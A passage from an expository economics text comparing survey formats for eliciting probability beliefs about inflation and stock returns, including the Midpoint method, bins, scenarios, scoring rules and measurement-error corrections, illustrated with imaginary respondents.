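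Pavlova (2024), in *Framing Effects in Consumer Expectations Surveys*, tested a question in which respondents give a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value instead of probabilities. The researcher then constructs a triangular distribution that starts at the minimum, *a*, peaks at the most likely value, *c*, and ends at the maximum, *b*. Its mean is (a + b + c)/3 and its variance is (a² + b² + c² − ab − bc − ac)/18.

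The test was part of the Bundesbank's September 2020 household survey, with about 1,000 people in each group. When the question was about the "inflation rate", the average implied mean was 2.1% with bins and 4.3% with the three values. The average standard deviation was 1.8 points with bins and 0.9 with the three values. A few very high answers explain much of the difference in means, which shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.1 in regressions that give outliers less weight. The standard deviation was clearly lower with the three values, with or without this adjustment.

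Part of that lower spread probably comes from treating the minimum and maximum as hard limits. Eyting and Schmidt asked people for the lowest and highest number of heads they thought possible in 100 coin flips, and then for the probabilities of results inside and outside that range. About 80% gave some probability to numbers outside their limits, though usually no more than 10% at either end. The most accurate format in the experiment with made-up elections also began by asking for limits and a most likely value, but then asked for probabilities at the limits.

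Other surveys ask for percentiles. Duke University's survey of chief financial officers asks for a range that has an 80% chance of containing the return on the S&P 500, which normally means the 10th and 90th percentiles. Ben would answer −40% and 16%. If he thought the chance of a crash was 9% instead of 15%, he would answer 12% and 16%, and the data would not show that he still thought a crash was possible.

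The *Midpoint method* finds percentiles by having respondents choose repeatedly between two ranges. Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann (2025) adapted it from decision theory in *A Choice-Based Approach to the Measurement of Inflation Expectations*. Respondents give a minimum and a maximum, and the software splits the range in half and asks which half is more likely to contain the outcome. It then moves the dividing point halfway into the range they chose and asks again, until two successive dividing points are less than 1.5 percentage points apart. The two ranges should then seem about equally likely, so the last dividing point is the median. The software finds the 25th and 75th percentiles by splitting the ranges below and above the median in the same way.

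Here are the choices of an imaginary respondent who thinks inflation will be between 0% and 20%.

| Searching for | Ranges offered | More likely | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0–10% or 10–20% | Higher | |
| | 0–15% or 15–20% | Lower | |
| | 0–12.5% or 12.5–20% | Lower | 11.25% |
| 25th percentile | 0–5.63% or 5.63–11.25% | Higher | |
| | 0–8.44% or 8.44–11.25% | Lower | 7.03% |
| 75th percentile | 11.25–15.63% or 15.63–20% | Lower | |
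| | 11.25–13.44% or 13.44–20% | Lower | 12.34% |

Each of the four resulting ranges holds a quarter of the probability. If all values within a range are equally likely, her mean is 10.2%. But the top range runs from 12.34% to 20%, and if she said 20% only to be safe and expects nothing above 15%, her mean is closer to 9.5%.

The questions are worded without probabilities, but early mistakes affect everything that follows. In their online appendix, Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues warn about this and about people choosing at random once the two ranges seem equally likely. For example, after Ben's first five choices, the software puts his median at 11.6%, just below the 12% he has in mind. The crash is then the only outcome he believes in between −40% and 11.6%, so he keeps choosing the lower part, and his 25th percentile ends up at −39.2% instead of 12%.

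| Format | What Ben answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of a return below −30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His actual beliefs | | 6.0% | 19.4 | 15% |
| Vanguard bins, midpoints | 15 in the lowest, 85 in the middle | 2.5% | 17.9 | 15% |
| Three scenarios | −40%, 12%, 16%, with 15, 40, 45 | 6.0% | 19.4 | 15% |
| Limits and one probability | −40%, 16%, then 85% | −2.2% | 12.9 | 5% |
| Limits and most likely value | −40%, 16%, 16% | −2.7% | 13.2 | 3% |
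| 10th and 90th percentiles, normal curve | −40%, 16% | −12.0% | 21.8 | 20% |
| Midpoint method | −40%, 16%, then eleven choices | −6.2% | 23.6 | 30% |

Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues show that even two choices per percentile come fairly close to the true distribution when it is smooth and lopsided. Ben's beliefs are harder to measure because formats that ask for no probabilities have to infer the chance of a crash from an assumed shape, and that shape is wrong for people like him.

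### Testing the Midpoint method

Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues compared the Midpoint method with bins in two online surveys about inflation over the next 12 months. The British survey had 811 respondents in September 2023, when inflation was 6.3%. Some respondents saw the SCE's bins, and others saw the same bins centred on their own point forecast. The American survey had 4,018 respondents in November 2024, when inflation was 2.6%, and used only the Midpoint method and the SCE's bins.

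| | UK: Midpoint | UK: SCE bins | UK: centred bins | US: Midpoint | US: SCE bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average implied mean | 6.21% | 5.09% | 6.27% | 3.99% | 2.75% |
| Disagreement | 3.65 | 2.98 | 3.88 | 6.01 | 2.75 |
| Average standard deviation | 1.46 | 3.78 | 3.14 | 1.30 | 3.36 |
| Probability given to deflation | 1.4% or 2.8% | 13.3% | 7.1% | 4% | 17.3% |

The two figures for deflation in the first column come from two versions of the method, one of which stopped after two choices per percentile.

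In the British survey, centring the bins on each person's forecast alone brought the mean and the disagreement into line with the Midpoint method. The standard deviation was still more than twice as large as under that method, probably because the centred bins were as wide as the originals.

The deflation probabilities collected with the SCE's bins are hard to explain as real beliefs. Under the Midpoint method, only 11.4% of American respondents gave a negative number as the lowest inflation rate they thought possible. Similar respondents who used the SCE's bins gave deflation an average probability of 17.3%.

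The American survey also showed people figures calculated from their own answers, without saying where the figures came from, and asked whether they agreed with them. One figure was the chance of deflation. Among people who had used bins, 46% agreed with it and 42% thought it should be lower. Among those who had used the Midpoint method, 56% agreed, 26% thought it should be higher and 18% lower. So bins probably overstate the chance of deflation, while the Midpoint method probably understates it by a smaller amount. The two methods did about equally well on the median, with 60% agreeing after the Midpoint method and 58% after bins.

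The two methods also gave different results for spending plans. The survey gave some people, chosen at random, professional forecasts of inflation, which shifted their expectations. It then asked whether it was a good time to buy durable goods, property or a car. Economists expect people who foresee higher inflation to be keener to buy now. When expectations were measured with the Midpoint method, higher expected inflation had a small positive effect on all three answers. With bins, the effect was significantly negative for property and indistinguishable from zero for the other two. These results favour the Midpoint method only if the economists' theory is right.

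Despite the extra choices in the Midpoint method, Americans rated it and the bins as equally difficult. They took an average of 123 seconds to answer with the Midpoint method and 140 seconds with bins. Of about 2,000 people, 30 dropped out during the Midpoint questions and 40 during the bins.

None of these comparisons shows what people believed, so Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues ran an experiment with a known answer. Each of 610 people saw 20 numbers drawn from a set of 100, then reported how likely another draw was to take various values. Some sets were symmetric and others had a long tail of high values. The table shows the median error across participants.

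| Set of numbers | Quantity | True value | Midpoint error | SCE bins error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Mean | 3.00 | +0.31 | −1.10 |
| | Standard deviation | 3.71 | −0.10 | +0.58 |
| | Chance of a negative number | 21% | −3.2 points | +11.0 points |
| Long upper tail | Mean | 3.02 | +0.84 | −1.42 |
| | Standard deviation | 3.93 | +0.04 | +0.77 |
| | Chance of a negative number | 26% | −9.7 points | +11.0 points |

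The Midpoint method came closer than the bins to the correct mean and standard deviation. The bins pulled the mean more than a third of the way towards zero, the centre of their scale. The Midpoint method was clearly better at measuring the chance of a negative number only for the symmetric set. For the other set, it typically gave about 16% instead of 26%, an error nearly as large as that of the bins. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues attribute the Midpoint method's error to people's reluctance to name a negative number as their minimum.

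The experiment probably makes bins look better at measuring the standard deviation than they are. The true standard deviations were close to 3.8, which is about what people in the experiment with thirteen scales reported on the SCE's bins when asked about inflation. Someone who spread her points over the usual six bins without thinking would therefore have looked quite accurate. In the surveys, bins gave standard deviations about 2.6 times as large as the Midpoint method did, but in the laboratory the gap was only about 20%, so the experiment doesn't settle which format was more accurate in the surveys.

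### Bins and scenarios for the same people

Comparing two groups shows how average answers differ between formats, but not how much one person's answers change. In *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024) gave both formats to the same American households in November 2020, when inflation was 1.2% and unemployment was 6.7%. For both inflation and unemployment, respondents gave a point forecast, filled in the bins and answered a question with three scenarios. The inflation question used the SCE's ten bins, and the unemployment question used seven, from "less than 4%" to "more than 20%".

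The averages in the table give outliers less weight. The overlap is the part of the scale that a person considered possible in both formats, divided by the average width of the two ranges.

| | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Average point forecast | 3.6% | 9.4% |
| Average implied mean, bins | 2.5% | 10.5% |
| Average implied mean, scenarios | 4.1% | 8.8% |
| Average standard deviation, bins | 4.0 | 3.3 |
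| Average standard deviation, scenarios | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Average overlap | 35% | 58% |

The households put the chance of deflation at about 33.5% in the bins and 1.3% in the scenarios. Boctor and colleagues had excluded anyone whose point forecast was below −1%, which lowers both figures but can't explain the gap, because the same people gave both answers. About 29% of respondents used all ten inflation bins, including the one for deflation of 12% or more. They may have felt they had to put something in every box.

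Scenarios also had problems. About 26% of respondents effectively named a single inflation rate and gave it a 100% probability, compared with 20% who used only one bin. With no preset scale to limit their answers, some people also named very high rates. Before adjusting for outliers, the average implied mean for inflation was 11.6% with scenarios and 2.8% with bins. With scenarios, a tenth of respondents had an implied mean of 34% or higher, which the SCE's bins can't record.

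The two formats agreed better on unemployment. Boctor and colleagues suggest that the unemployment bins covered more of what people thought possible. Unemployment also can't be negative, so respondents didn't face five bins of negative values they had never considered. Many people find inflation confusing, and 58% of respondents gave three separate scenarios for it, compared with 83% for unemployment.

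Boctor and colleagues cautiously prefer scenarios to bins. Their main evidence is that point forecasts, which people give without seeing a scale, agreed better with the scenarios. A one-point difference between two people's inflation forecasts was associated with a difference of 0.61 points in their scenario means but only 0.11 points in their bin means. But point forecasts and scenarios both ask people to type an inflation rate, so someone with a mistaken idea of inflation would make the same mistake in both.

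### Paying people for accurate answers

Economists who run laboratory experiments often pay more for accurate answers, on the theory that people will think harder and report what they believe. The payment rule has to make honesty the best strategy. For bins, a common choice is the *quadratic scoring rule*:

score = 1 + 2pₖ − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₅²),

where pₖ is the probability, written as a fraction, that the person gave to the bin containing the actual outcome. Scores run from 0 to 2. If Ben reports 15% for a crash and 85% for the middle bin, he scores 1.955 if the return falls in the middle bin and 0.555 if there is a crash. Given his beliefs, his average score is 1.745. If he leaves out the crash and puts 100% in the middle bin, his average falls to 1.70.

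If the researcher paid the score in cash, risk-averse people would have a reason to spread their probabilities more evenly to avoid a very low payment. Eyting and Schmidt therefore turned the score into a chance of winning €10. A person who only wants the prize should maximize that chance regardless of her attitude to risk, although studies disagree about whether this works in practice. Reporting honestly would raise Ben's chance from 85% to 87.25%, a gain worth about 22 cents, which is a weak reason to report a rare event carefully.

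Eyting and Schmidt also used payments instead of asking for probabilities. Their students gave three forecasts of the same quantity, under different penalties for guessing too high or too low. Suppose each point of underestimation costs *a* and each point of overestimation costs *b*. Raising a forecast by a point costs *b* if the outcome is below it and saves *a* if the outcome is above it. At the best forecast, the expected cost equals the expected saving, so the chance of an outcome below the forecast is a/(a + b). The best forecast is therefore the 25th percentile when overestimating costs three times as much as underestimating, the median when both cost the same, and the 75th percentile when underestimating costs three times as much.

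Ben's best answers would be 12%, 12% and 16%. A normal curve with the same interquartile range would have a standard deviation of only 3 points and almost no chance of a crash. Researchers could ask for more extreme percentiles by making the penalties more unequal, but for a 1-in-100 event the penalty for missing in one direction would have to be 99 times the penalty for missing in the other.

The experiment compared this format with four bins, using 282 students and five quantities, including the number of dots on a screen and a past temperature in Frankfurt. Each student answered before and after receiving weak or strong information. The bins produced distributions that were too narrow in eight of the fifteen cases, while the three forecasts never did. But when students had little information, the forecasts were biased for the dots and the temperature, and for the dots they were also clearly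 less accurate than the bins. The bins may have helped by showing students which values were plausible. Students answered the first forecasting question 25% faster than the first bin question, which took 96 seconds on average, and they felt less insecure.

Large surveys rarely use payment rules like these. Vanguard would have to keep track of thousands of small prizes for a year, until the return that respondents predicted is known. It would also have to explain the rule in a survey that is meant to be short. A €10 prize would hardly matter to Vanguard's wealthy clients, while a large one could tempt them to look up a professional's forecast. With a large prize, they might also use the survey as insurance, by claiming that a crash is likely so that they win money if one happens.

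Eyting and Schmidt tested whether their question still works with hypothetical penalties. They asked 89 people about coin flips and told them their answers wouldn't affect their pay. The answers were still informative, and the comparison with bins came out much as before. But the test had no paid group answering the same question, so it can't show how payment would have changed the answers.

### Would it be worth giving up bins for stock returns?

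Switching to a format without preset bins would make it hard to compare a long-running survey's new answers with its old ones. The British results suggest that replacing the SCE's bins with the Midpoint method would immediately cut measured uncertainty by more than half. Running both formats side by side for a while would let researchers link the old and new averages, as it would after a change of bins, but it wouldn't make one person's new answers comparable with her earlier ones.

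Bins also fit on one screen, though this helps survey designers more than respondents, since the Midpoint method was no slower. Respondents would need to make more choices for stock returns than for inflation. A respondent with limits of 0% and 20% makes about seven choices, while one with limits of −40% and 40% would make about thirteen at the same precision. Reducing the precision from 1.5 percentage points to six would bring the number back to seven and lose little, because few investors can tell a median return of 6% from one of 9%.

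The strongest reason to keep the Vanguard bins is that they measure the disaster probability directly. Altig and colleagues, who rejected preset bins for firms, say such bins can work well when researchers and respondents agree on the plausible range. Vanguard's respondents all forecast the same market, and they put little probability in the top bin, so the problem the SCE had with high inflation hardly arises.

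The evidence against bins also comes mostly from questions about inflation, which is rarely negative. Including bins for deflation can add a lot of false probability when respondents had never considered it. Investors have good reason to consider losses, and Vanguard respondents on average gave a loss of more than 10% a probability less than five points above its historical frequency. Bins may have exaggerated that probability somewhat, but not as much as the SCE's bins exaggerated the probability of deflation. For returns, the Midpoint method's weakness may matter more. Many people in the survey that Gouret studied said that a stock fund could not possibly lose money over a year. Anyone who therefore gave a minimum return of zero or higher would get a disaster probability of zero, whatever they chose afterwards.

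Nobody seems to have compared these formats directly for stock returns. Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues suggest using their method for stock returns, and Pavlova mentions a survey that asked Dutch investors for a minimum, a maximum and a point forecast for the AEX, the main Dutch share index. To test an alternative, the Vanguard survey could ask a random half of respondents for three scenarios and then for the chance of a loss of more than 30%. The scenarios would distinguish Anna from Clara, and the extra question would still measure the probability of a disaster.

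## Whether a stated forecast and an implied mean are the same belief

Vanguard respondents type a forecast for the one-year stock return and then assign probabilities to bins for the same return. Their beliefs can hardly change between the two questions, so each person's forecast should be close to the mean that researchers calculate from the bins. Giglio and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.49 between the two, so either one accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other.

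Stated forecasts and implied means differ mostly for individual respondents, and their averages are closer. The average forecast, 4.64%, lies between the 4.5% and 5.9% that the average bin answers imply, depending on the value assigned to the middle bin.

### What "expect" leaves open

The Vanguard question has no instruction on which number to give when several returns are possible, so Ben could still answer 6%, 12% or 16%, while the mean implied by his bins, calculated from their midpoints, is 2.5%. Manski criticizes surveys of forecasters on this point, and he thinks the criticism applies to anyone forecasting an uncertain event.

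Laboratory researchers can pay people in a way that gives them a reason to report the mean of their beliefs. *Choosing The Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation* (2022) uses the example of a person guessing what share of the other participants will join a political protest. If x is the true share and r is the guess, a payment of A − B(x − r)², where A and B are constants, makes the mean the best answer. Other payment rules make the median or the mode the best answer.

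The choice between mode and mean can matter a lot. In one example the mode is 0.142 and the mean is 0.273, so the same person could answer 14% or 27%. News can also move the two in opposite directions. If she learns something that pulls her beliefs towards 0.17, which lies between them, her mode rises and her mean falls. A researcher who collected modes would conclude that she now expects a bigger protest, and one who collected means would conclude that she expects a smaller one.

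Vanguard doesn't pay respondents for their answers, so they choose their own meaning of "expect". The choice matters most for people who worry about a crash, because a small chance of a large loss lowers the mean but hardly moves the median or the mode. If an investor moves one percentage point of probability from the middle bin to the crash bin, her implied mean, calculated from bin midpoints, falls by 0.5 points. Yet stated forecasts were only 0.212 points lower for each extra percentage point of disaster probability.

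That gap would appear if many respondents forecast a normal year and left out the possibility of a crash. It would also appear if the disaster probabilities contained a lot of error, which would flatten the slope. People who assign more probability to large losses also tend to assign more to large gains, which offsets some of the effect on their forecasts.

### Wide bins and hasty answers

Anna and Clara can't be told apart from their answers in these bins. If everyone were as sure as they are, we could learn almost nothing from the bins about who was more optimistic. Wide bins lose much less information about the beliefs of people who are unsure. Suppose two investors have bell-shaped beliefs with a standard deviation of 18 points, one centred on 6% and the other on 16%. The table shows the probabilities they would enter if they reported those beliefs exactly.

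| Centre of beliefs | Below −30% | −30% to −10% | −10% to 30% | 30% to 40% | Above 40% | Implied mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2.3% | 16.4% | 72.2% | 6.2% | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| 16% | 0.5% | 6.9% | 70.7% | 12.7% | 9.1% | 14.5% |

The middle bin barely changes, but the outer bins together recover 7.8 of the ten points. At least half of Vanguard responses put 25% or more of the probability outside the middle bin, so bin width probably explains only part of the low correlation.

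Carelessness and rounding would lower it too. If the two answers were equally noisy and their errors unrelated, a correlation of 0.49 would mean that about half of the variation in each was error. (Having both answers lets researchers correct for some of this noise.)

Some people may not have a belief to report. Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Have Economic Expectations?*, note that people often pay little attention to the economy and give fragile answers that depend on context. They developed a survey measure to identify people who can recall an expectation they had already formed. An investor who has never thought about next year's return may make up a forecast on one screen, think about crashes for the first time on the next, and sincerely give two different views. This may be common. When two national surveys asked people how confident they were in their answers about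 the stock market, more than half said that they had no idea of the chance or that nobody could know it.

### Professionals who disagree with themselves

Professional forecasters are good subjects for testing what "expect" means, because they are used to probabilities and their surveys have narrow bins. Engelberg and colleagues compared point forecasts of GDP growth and inflation in the US SPF with the probabilities the same people assigned to bins. This comparison doesn't need a fitted curve, because the bin probabilities alone put limits on the mean, the median and the mode.

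For example, suppose a forecaster thinks growth of 3% to 4% is the most likely but sees some risk of a recession.

| Growth | Probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1% to 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 0% to 1% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% to 2% | 20% | 45% |
| 2% to 3% | 25% | 70% |
| 3% to 4% | 30% | 100% |

The respondent's mean must be between 1.5% and 2.5%, depending on where the probability lies inside each bin. Her median is between 2% and 3%. Her mode is between 3% and 4%, assuming that the most likely value is in the fullest bin. A point forecast of 1.7% could therefore only be her mean, 2.8% only her median, and 3.4% only her mode. A forecast of 4.5% would be more optimistic than any of the three.

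Most of the real point forecasts were close to the centre of the forecaster's distribution. Those that weren't tended to be more favourable about the economy than the distribution implied.

Some of this optimism could come from forecasters reporting the mode. In the example, the risk of a recession pulls the mean below the mode, so a forecaster who reports the most likely outcome will seem more optimistic than one who reports the average. But Engelberg and colleagues found the same optimism when they compared point forecasts with medians and modes, so the ambiguity of "expect" can't be the whole explanation. Forecasters may also update their point forecasts every quarter without updating their bin probabilities, but this would make the point forecasts consistently more optimistic only if the news kept getting better.

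The professionals' consistency is only mildly reassuring about investors. When a distribution is nearly symmetric, the mean, median and mode almost coincide, so a forecaster passes the test whichever one she gives. Investors who fear a crash have lopsided beliefs, so their mean, median and mode can differ more. The test would also be nearly useless on the Vanguard data because the bins are so wide. For the sample answer in the screenshots, the middle 80% of stated forecasts fits between the lower and upper limits on the mean.

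### Comparing both answers with the truth

If a person's stated forecast and implied mean disagree, at least one is a poor measure, but the disagreement doesn't show which. *Eliciting Expectations* (2024), by Hartzmark and Sussman, avoids this problem by giving participants a known distribution of percentage changes, such as returns. Some participants report its features directly, and others build a whole distribution.

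People who stated the mean directly gave answers that were very noisy and, on average, much too high. The distributions that people built gave more accurate means. They also gave more accurate volatilities (standard deviations) than people's confidence intervals, which were unreliable for this purpose. But whichever format they used, participants accurately reported *differences* in means and volatilities between assets. For instance, someone who sees one asset with an average return of 4% and another with 9% might state 10% and 15%, which are both too high but still five points apart.

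This suggests that the stated forecast measures the level of expected returns less well than the implied mean does. Noise in the direct answers would also help explain the correlation of 0.49, but the upward bias would not, because adding the same amount to everyone's forecast leaves a correlation unchanged.

The Vanguard averages, however, do not show a large upward bias. When calculated from bin midpoints, the average implied mean is more than a percentage point above the average stated forecast. One reason may be that the experiment tests how well people summarise numbers they have been shown, whereas investors draw on news, memory and opinion. The bins also matter, because researchers who know the true distribution can check whether a scale suits it, while survey designers have to choose cut points without knowing what people believe.

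Answers to direct questions also depend on the form of the question. In three experiments on forecasting prices, people gave forecasts 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points a month higher when the question asked for a return instead of a price. Even the smaller gap compounds to about 14% over a year. However, people who saw past returns in a bar chart gave lower forecasts than people who saw past prices in a line chart.

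### Do people mix fear into their answers?

A person's stated forecast could match the mean implied by her bin probabilities, and both could still misstate what she believes. The finance economist John Cochrane has suggested that investors who say what they "expect" may be weighting each outcome by how much it would hurt as well as by how likely it is. He reasons that the combined number is a good enough guide for decisions, so people may well have it in mind when a survey asks for their expectations.

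Suppose Henry thinks stocks will either gain 20% or lose 30%. A crash would leave him short of money, so an extra dollar would be worth 2.25 times as much to him after a crash as after a good year.

| Return | What Henry believes | Value of an extra dollar | Product | Product as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1 | 0.80 | 64% |
| −30% | 20% | 2.25 | 0.45 | 36% |

The last column contains what economists call *risk-neutral probabilities*. Henry believes that stocks will return 10% on average (0.80 × 20% − 0.20 × 30%). If he answered with the risk-neutral probabilities, he would report a 36% chance of a crash and an expected return of 2%.

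If Henry's savings account pays 2%, he will buy stocks until their weighted return is also 2%. While it is higher, he gains by his own reckoning when he moves a dollar from savings into stocks. But the more stocks he owns, the more a crash would hurt him, so the weight on the crash rises and the weighted return falls. The same is true of an optimist, who buys more stocks before stopping. So if people report risk-neutral expectations, everyone who can trade freely should forecast a stock return equal to the *risk-free rate*, the return on a safe asset, whatever they believe and however much they dislike losses.

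Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2021) tested this prediction in *Do survey expectations of stock returns reflect risk adjustments?*, using several surveys of individual investors, professional investors, economists and chief financial officers, some going back to the 1980s. Stock return forecasts exceeded Treasury yields by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the survey and the period. The result changed little when they replaced Treasury yields with mortgage rates, which may better reflect investors' borrowing costs.

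Individual investors and financial officers also gave forecasts furthest above the risk-free rate when stock prices were high relative to dividends. Under the risk-neutral hypothesis, any gap between a forecast and the risk-free rate should be random error, unrelated to the state of the market. This prediction holds even if people's beliefs are inaccurate or differ from one another, so the pattern is strong evidence against the hypothesis.

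The Vanguard answers also contradict it. The average forecast was 4.64% between 2017 and mid-2020, when one-year Treasury yields stayed below 3%, and negative in April 2025, when those yields were close to 4%.

People might instead shade their answers towards bad outcomes without going all the way to the risk-free rate, which is harder to test. Adam and colleagues looked for this by comparing forecasts with the returns that followed. On average the forecasts were about right, and investors were too optimistic about as often as they were too pessimistic. Professional forecasts of GDP and unemployment showed no systematic pessimism either.

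This second test is weaker. It treats accurate forecasts as the benchmark, so investors who were privately too optimistic and lowered their answers would look unbiased. Stock returns are also very noisy. With a standard deviation of about 20 points a year, the average of 35 yearly returns has a standard error of 3.4 points, so a pessimistic bias of a point or two could easily go undetected.

Both tests also concern forecasts of returns, and a tilt could be larger for the probability of a rare event. If investors believed a crash had its historical chance of 3.7% but gave it one and a half times the normal weight, they would report 5.4%, close to the average disaster probability of 5.3%. This would lower their implied mean by less than one point. The people who greatly overestimated their chances of being burgled or dying may have made this kind of mistake, or they may simply have been misinformed.

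Fear-weighting is not a good explanation for the correlation of 0.49. If people weighted both answers in the same way, the forecast and the implied mean would still match. The correlation would fall only if people weighted one answer and not the other, or if the bins made some of them think about a crash they had ignored when they gave the forecast.

### Choosing between the two answers

Only the bins can measure the disaster probability and individual uncertainty. For the average level of expected returns, the experiments with a known distribution also favour the bins, but the Vanguard figure depends heavily on the value assigned to the middle bin. Researchers who need the average level should report both the stated forecast and the implied mean, and check whether their conclusions hold with each.

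The stated forecast is better for comparing people whose beliefs fall within the same bin and for following small changes over time. Participants in Hartzmark and Sussman's experiments reported differences correctly even when the levels they reported were wrong. The forecast also responds to bad news that doesn't push anyone's beliefs across a cut point. In the crash of early 2020, the average forecast in the Vanguard survey fell by four to five percentage points, whereas the rise in the disaster probability would have lowered the average implied mean by only about two points.

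## How noisy the answers are, and whether they match what investors do

The correlation between stated forecasts and implied means is only 0.49, which suggests that both contain a lot of *measurement error*, the difference between what a person reports and what she believes. Random errors largely cancel out in an average of 2,000 answers, but they distort estimates of whether investors act on their beliefs.

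Suppose that each answer is a belief plus an error. Economists call the error *classical* if it averages zero and is unrelated to the belief. A researcher who compares people's answers with their portfolios will then find

estimated slope = true slope × Var(belief) / [Var(belief) + Var(error)],

where Var is the variance across people. The fraction is the *reliability* of the answers, the share of their variation that comes from real differences in belief. It can't exceed 1, so errors shrink the slope towards zero.

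For example, suppose that half of investors believe stocks will return 4% and half believe 8%, and that the second group holds eight percentage points more of its savings in stocks. The true slope is 2. The beliefs have a variance of 4, so if the errors in their answers also have a variance of 4, the reliability is 0.5 and the researcher finds a slope of 1. Someone who reports 10% probably believes 8% and holds the same portfolio as others who believe 8%.

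Errors in reported probabilities often depend on the true belief, so they are not classical. An investor who believes that a crash has a 2% chance can understate it by at most two points but can easily overstate it by ten. Errors may also be biased in one direction. In *How Should I Know?*, Chin, VanEpps and colleagues (2024) randomly asked Americans for the chance that stock prices would be either "higher" or "lower". Answers to both versions were biased towards 0%, which left a gap of more than ten percentage points between them in every monthly wave. The gap was smaller among people whom the researchers had made more confident about forecasting the market. Bin answers can't all be too low because they must add up to 100, but unsure respondents might still give too little to some bins and too much to others.

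### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can measure error directly by repeating a question before people have had time to change their minds. In *Correlated Beliefs and Lifecycle Behavior*, Choukhmane and Earnest (2026) surveyed about 1,000 American adults in July 2025 and another 1,000 in January 2026, including 600 from the first round. Respondents used a slider to forecast the average annual return on a stock index fund over 20 years, then answered the same question again at the end of the session. The correlation between the two answers was 0.55 in July and 0.52 in January.

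If a person's belief stays the same during the session, the difference between her two answers is the difference between two errors. The variance of that difference is twice the variance of one error. Half of it was 22.5 in July and 21.2 in January, so a typical error was almost five percentage points.

The change in people's answers between July and January had a variance of 69.3, of which errors in the two rounds account for 43.7, or 63%. Errors account for a smaller share of the variation in answers within a single round, a little over 40%, because much of the difference between people is real and lasting. Removing the errors raises the correlation between the rounds from 0.34 to 0.58.

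The method could understate the noise, because people who remember their first answer may repeat its error. It could also overstate the noise, because people may change their minds while answering the questions in between, which cover subjects such as house prices and inflation.

The 63% also applies only to point forecasts. Choukhmane and Earnest asked for whole distributions in pilot surveys, and the answers generally agreed with the point forecasts. They dropped these questions from the final survey because the questions made it longer and left respondents confused and inattentive. The size of the error doesn't carry over to Vanguard's clients either. Their forecasts of the ten-year return have a total variance of only 14.8 after trimming, which is less than the error variance alone in the other survey.

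The closest evidence on how noisy probability answers are comes from questions about survival. *Test-Retest Reliability of Subjective Survival Expectations* (De Bresser, 2016) compared two surveys that asked the same Dutch people for their chances of reaching certain ages. Half of the interview pairs were at most a week apart. The correlations between the two sets of answers ranged from 0.53 to 0.68.

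Only about a fifth of the answers matched exactly, partly because one survey used a scale from 0 to 100 and the other a scale from 0 to 10. De Bresser also counted pairs of answers that could differ only because of rounding. Assuming that each person rounded all their answers in the same way, 32% to 46% of pairs were consistent, depending on the age in the question. Under the most generous rule, 61% to 77% were consistent, but this includes pairs as far apart as 55% and 100%, because someone who believes 55% and rounds to the nearest 100 would answer 100%.

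The answers looked better when de Bresser combined all of each person's probabilities in one model. Lasting differences between people made up 90% of the variation that characteristics such as age and sex couldn't explain, and the correlation of these differences between the two surveys was 0.8 to 0.9. The other 10%, which came from people's movements from one year to the next, was much less consistent. If the same is true of stock returns, we can be fairly confident that Ben fears a crash more than Anna does, but less confident that a rise in his disaster probability from 10% to 15% reflects a change in his beliefs. (People's survival prospects also change less in a year than the stock market does, so de Bresser's surveys had less real change to detect.)

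### Stable beliefs or stable habits

Vanguard respondents answer the same questions every few months, so researchers can check how stable each person's answers are. The table shows results from Giglio and colleagues for repeat respondents up to February 2020. The middle column gives the share of variation that remains if we replace every answer with that person's average. The last column uses the average for each survey date instead.

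| Answer | Explained by the person | Explained by the survey date |
|---|---|---|
| Expected one-year stock return | 54.2% | 3.5% |
| Chance of losing more than 10% | 54.3% | 0.7% |
| Implied standard deviation, stocks | 57.4% | 0.4% |
| Implied standard deviation, GDP growth | 56.9% | 0.9% |
| Confidence in the stock answers | 62.0% | 0.5% |

Some of the explained variation in the middle column is an artefact, because averages of five answers per person would explain about a fifth of the variation even if the answers were pure noise. But when Giglio and colleagues raised the minimum number of answers from five to eight, the share for the implied standard deviation of stock returns barely changed, from 56.7% to 57.8%. In the RAND panel, among people who had answered at least 50 times, individual averages still explained 49% of the variation in the reported chance of a 20% fall in the market.

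People whose answers imply a high standard deviation for stock returns also tend to have a high one for GDP growth, with a correlation of 0.58. The correlation between their point forecasts for the two is only 0.26. An investor who feels unsure about the whole economy would spread her probability widely in both questions, but so would one who likes to put some in every range.

Vanguard could separate belief from habit by occasionally showing repeat respondents a different set of bins. People answering from habit would enter much the same percentages as before, instead of adjusting them to fit the new ranges as people with stable beliefs would. Comparing answers with portfolios is another test, because a habit of filling in boxes shouldn't affect how much a person invests in stocks.

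### Using one answer to correct the other

In the first 21 Vanguard waves, people who expected a one-year return one percentage point higher held, on average, 0.69 percentage points more of their portfolio in stocks than others of similar age, sex, region and wealth who answered in the same wave. Noise in the forecasts should make this estimate too low. Giglio and colleagues corrected for this with a second measure of the same belief, the mean implied by each person's probabilities.

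If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the two vary together only because of the belief itself. Their covariance therefore estimates the variance of beliefs without the errors. Leaving out the other characteristics, the correction is

corrected slope = Cov(stock share, forecast) / Cov(implied mean, forecast).

A researcher could equally well swap the forecast and the implied mean, so Giglio and colleagues combined both versions, which raised the slope from 0.69 to 1.18. In their 2025 review, which adds answers up to June 2025, they report a similar increase, from 0.69 to 1.10.

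The bins seem to measure a person's expected return less precisely than a direct question does, which is unsurprising when the middle bin is 40 points wide. In a rough calculation from the earlier figures, assuming classical errors, the reliability of the stated forecast is 0.69/1.18, or about 0.58. The correlation between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so a correlation of 0.49 gives a reliability of about 0.41 for the mean implied by the bins.

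The correction removes only errors that the two answers don't share. If a respondent forgets about dividends, both of her answers will be too low, and the corrected slope will still understate the true one. Giglio and colleagues think this probably happens to some extent but doubt that it matters much. One piece of evidence is that the slope was about the same for respondents who spent more than the median time on the survey as for those who spent less.

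### How strongly investors should react

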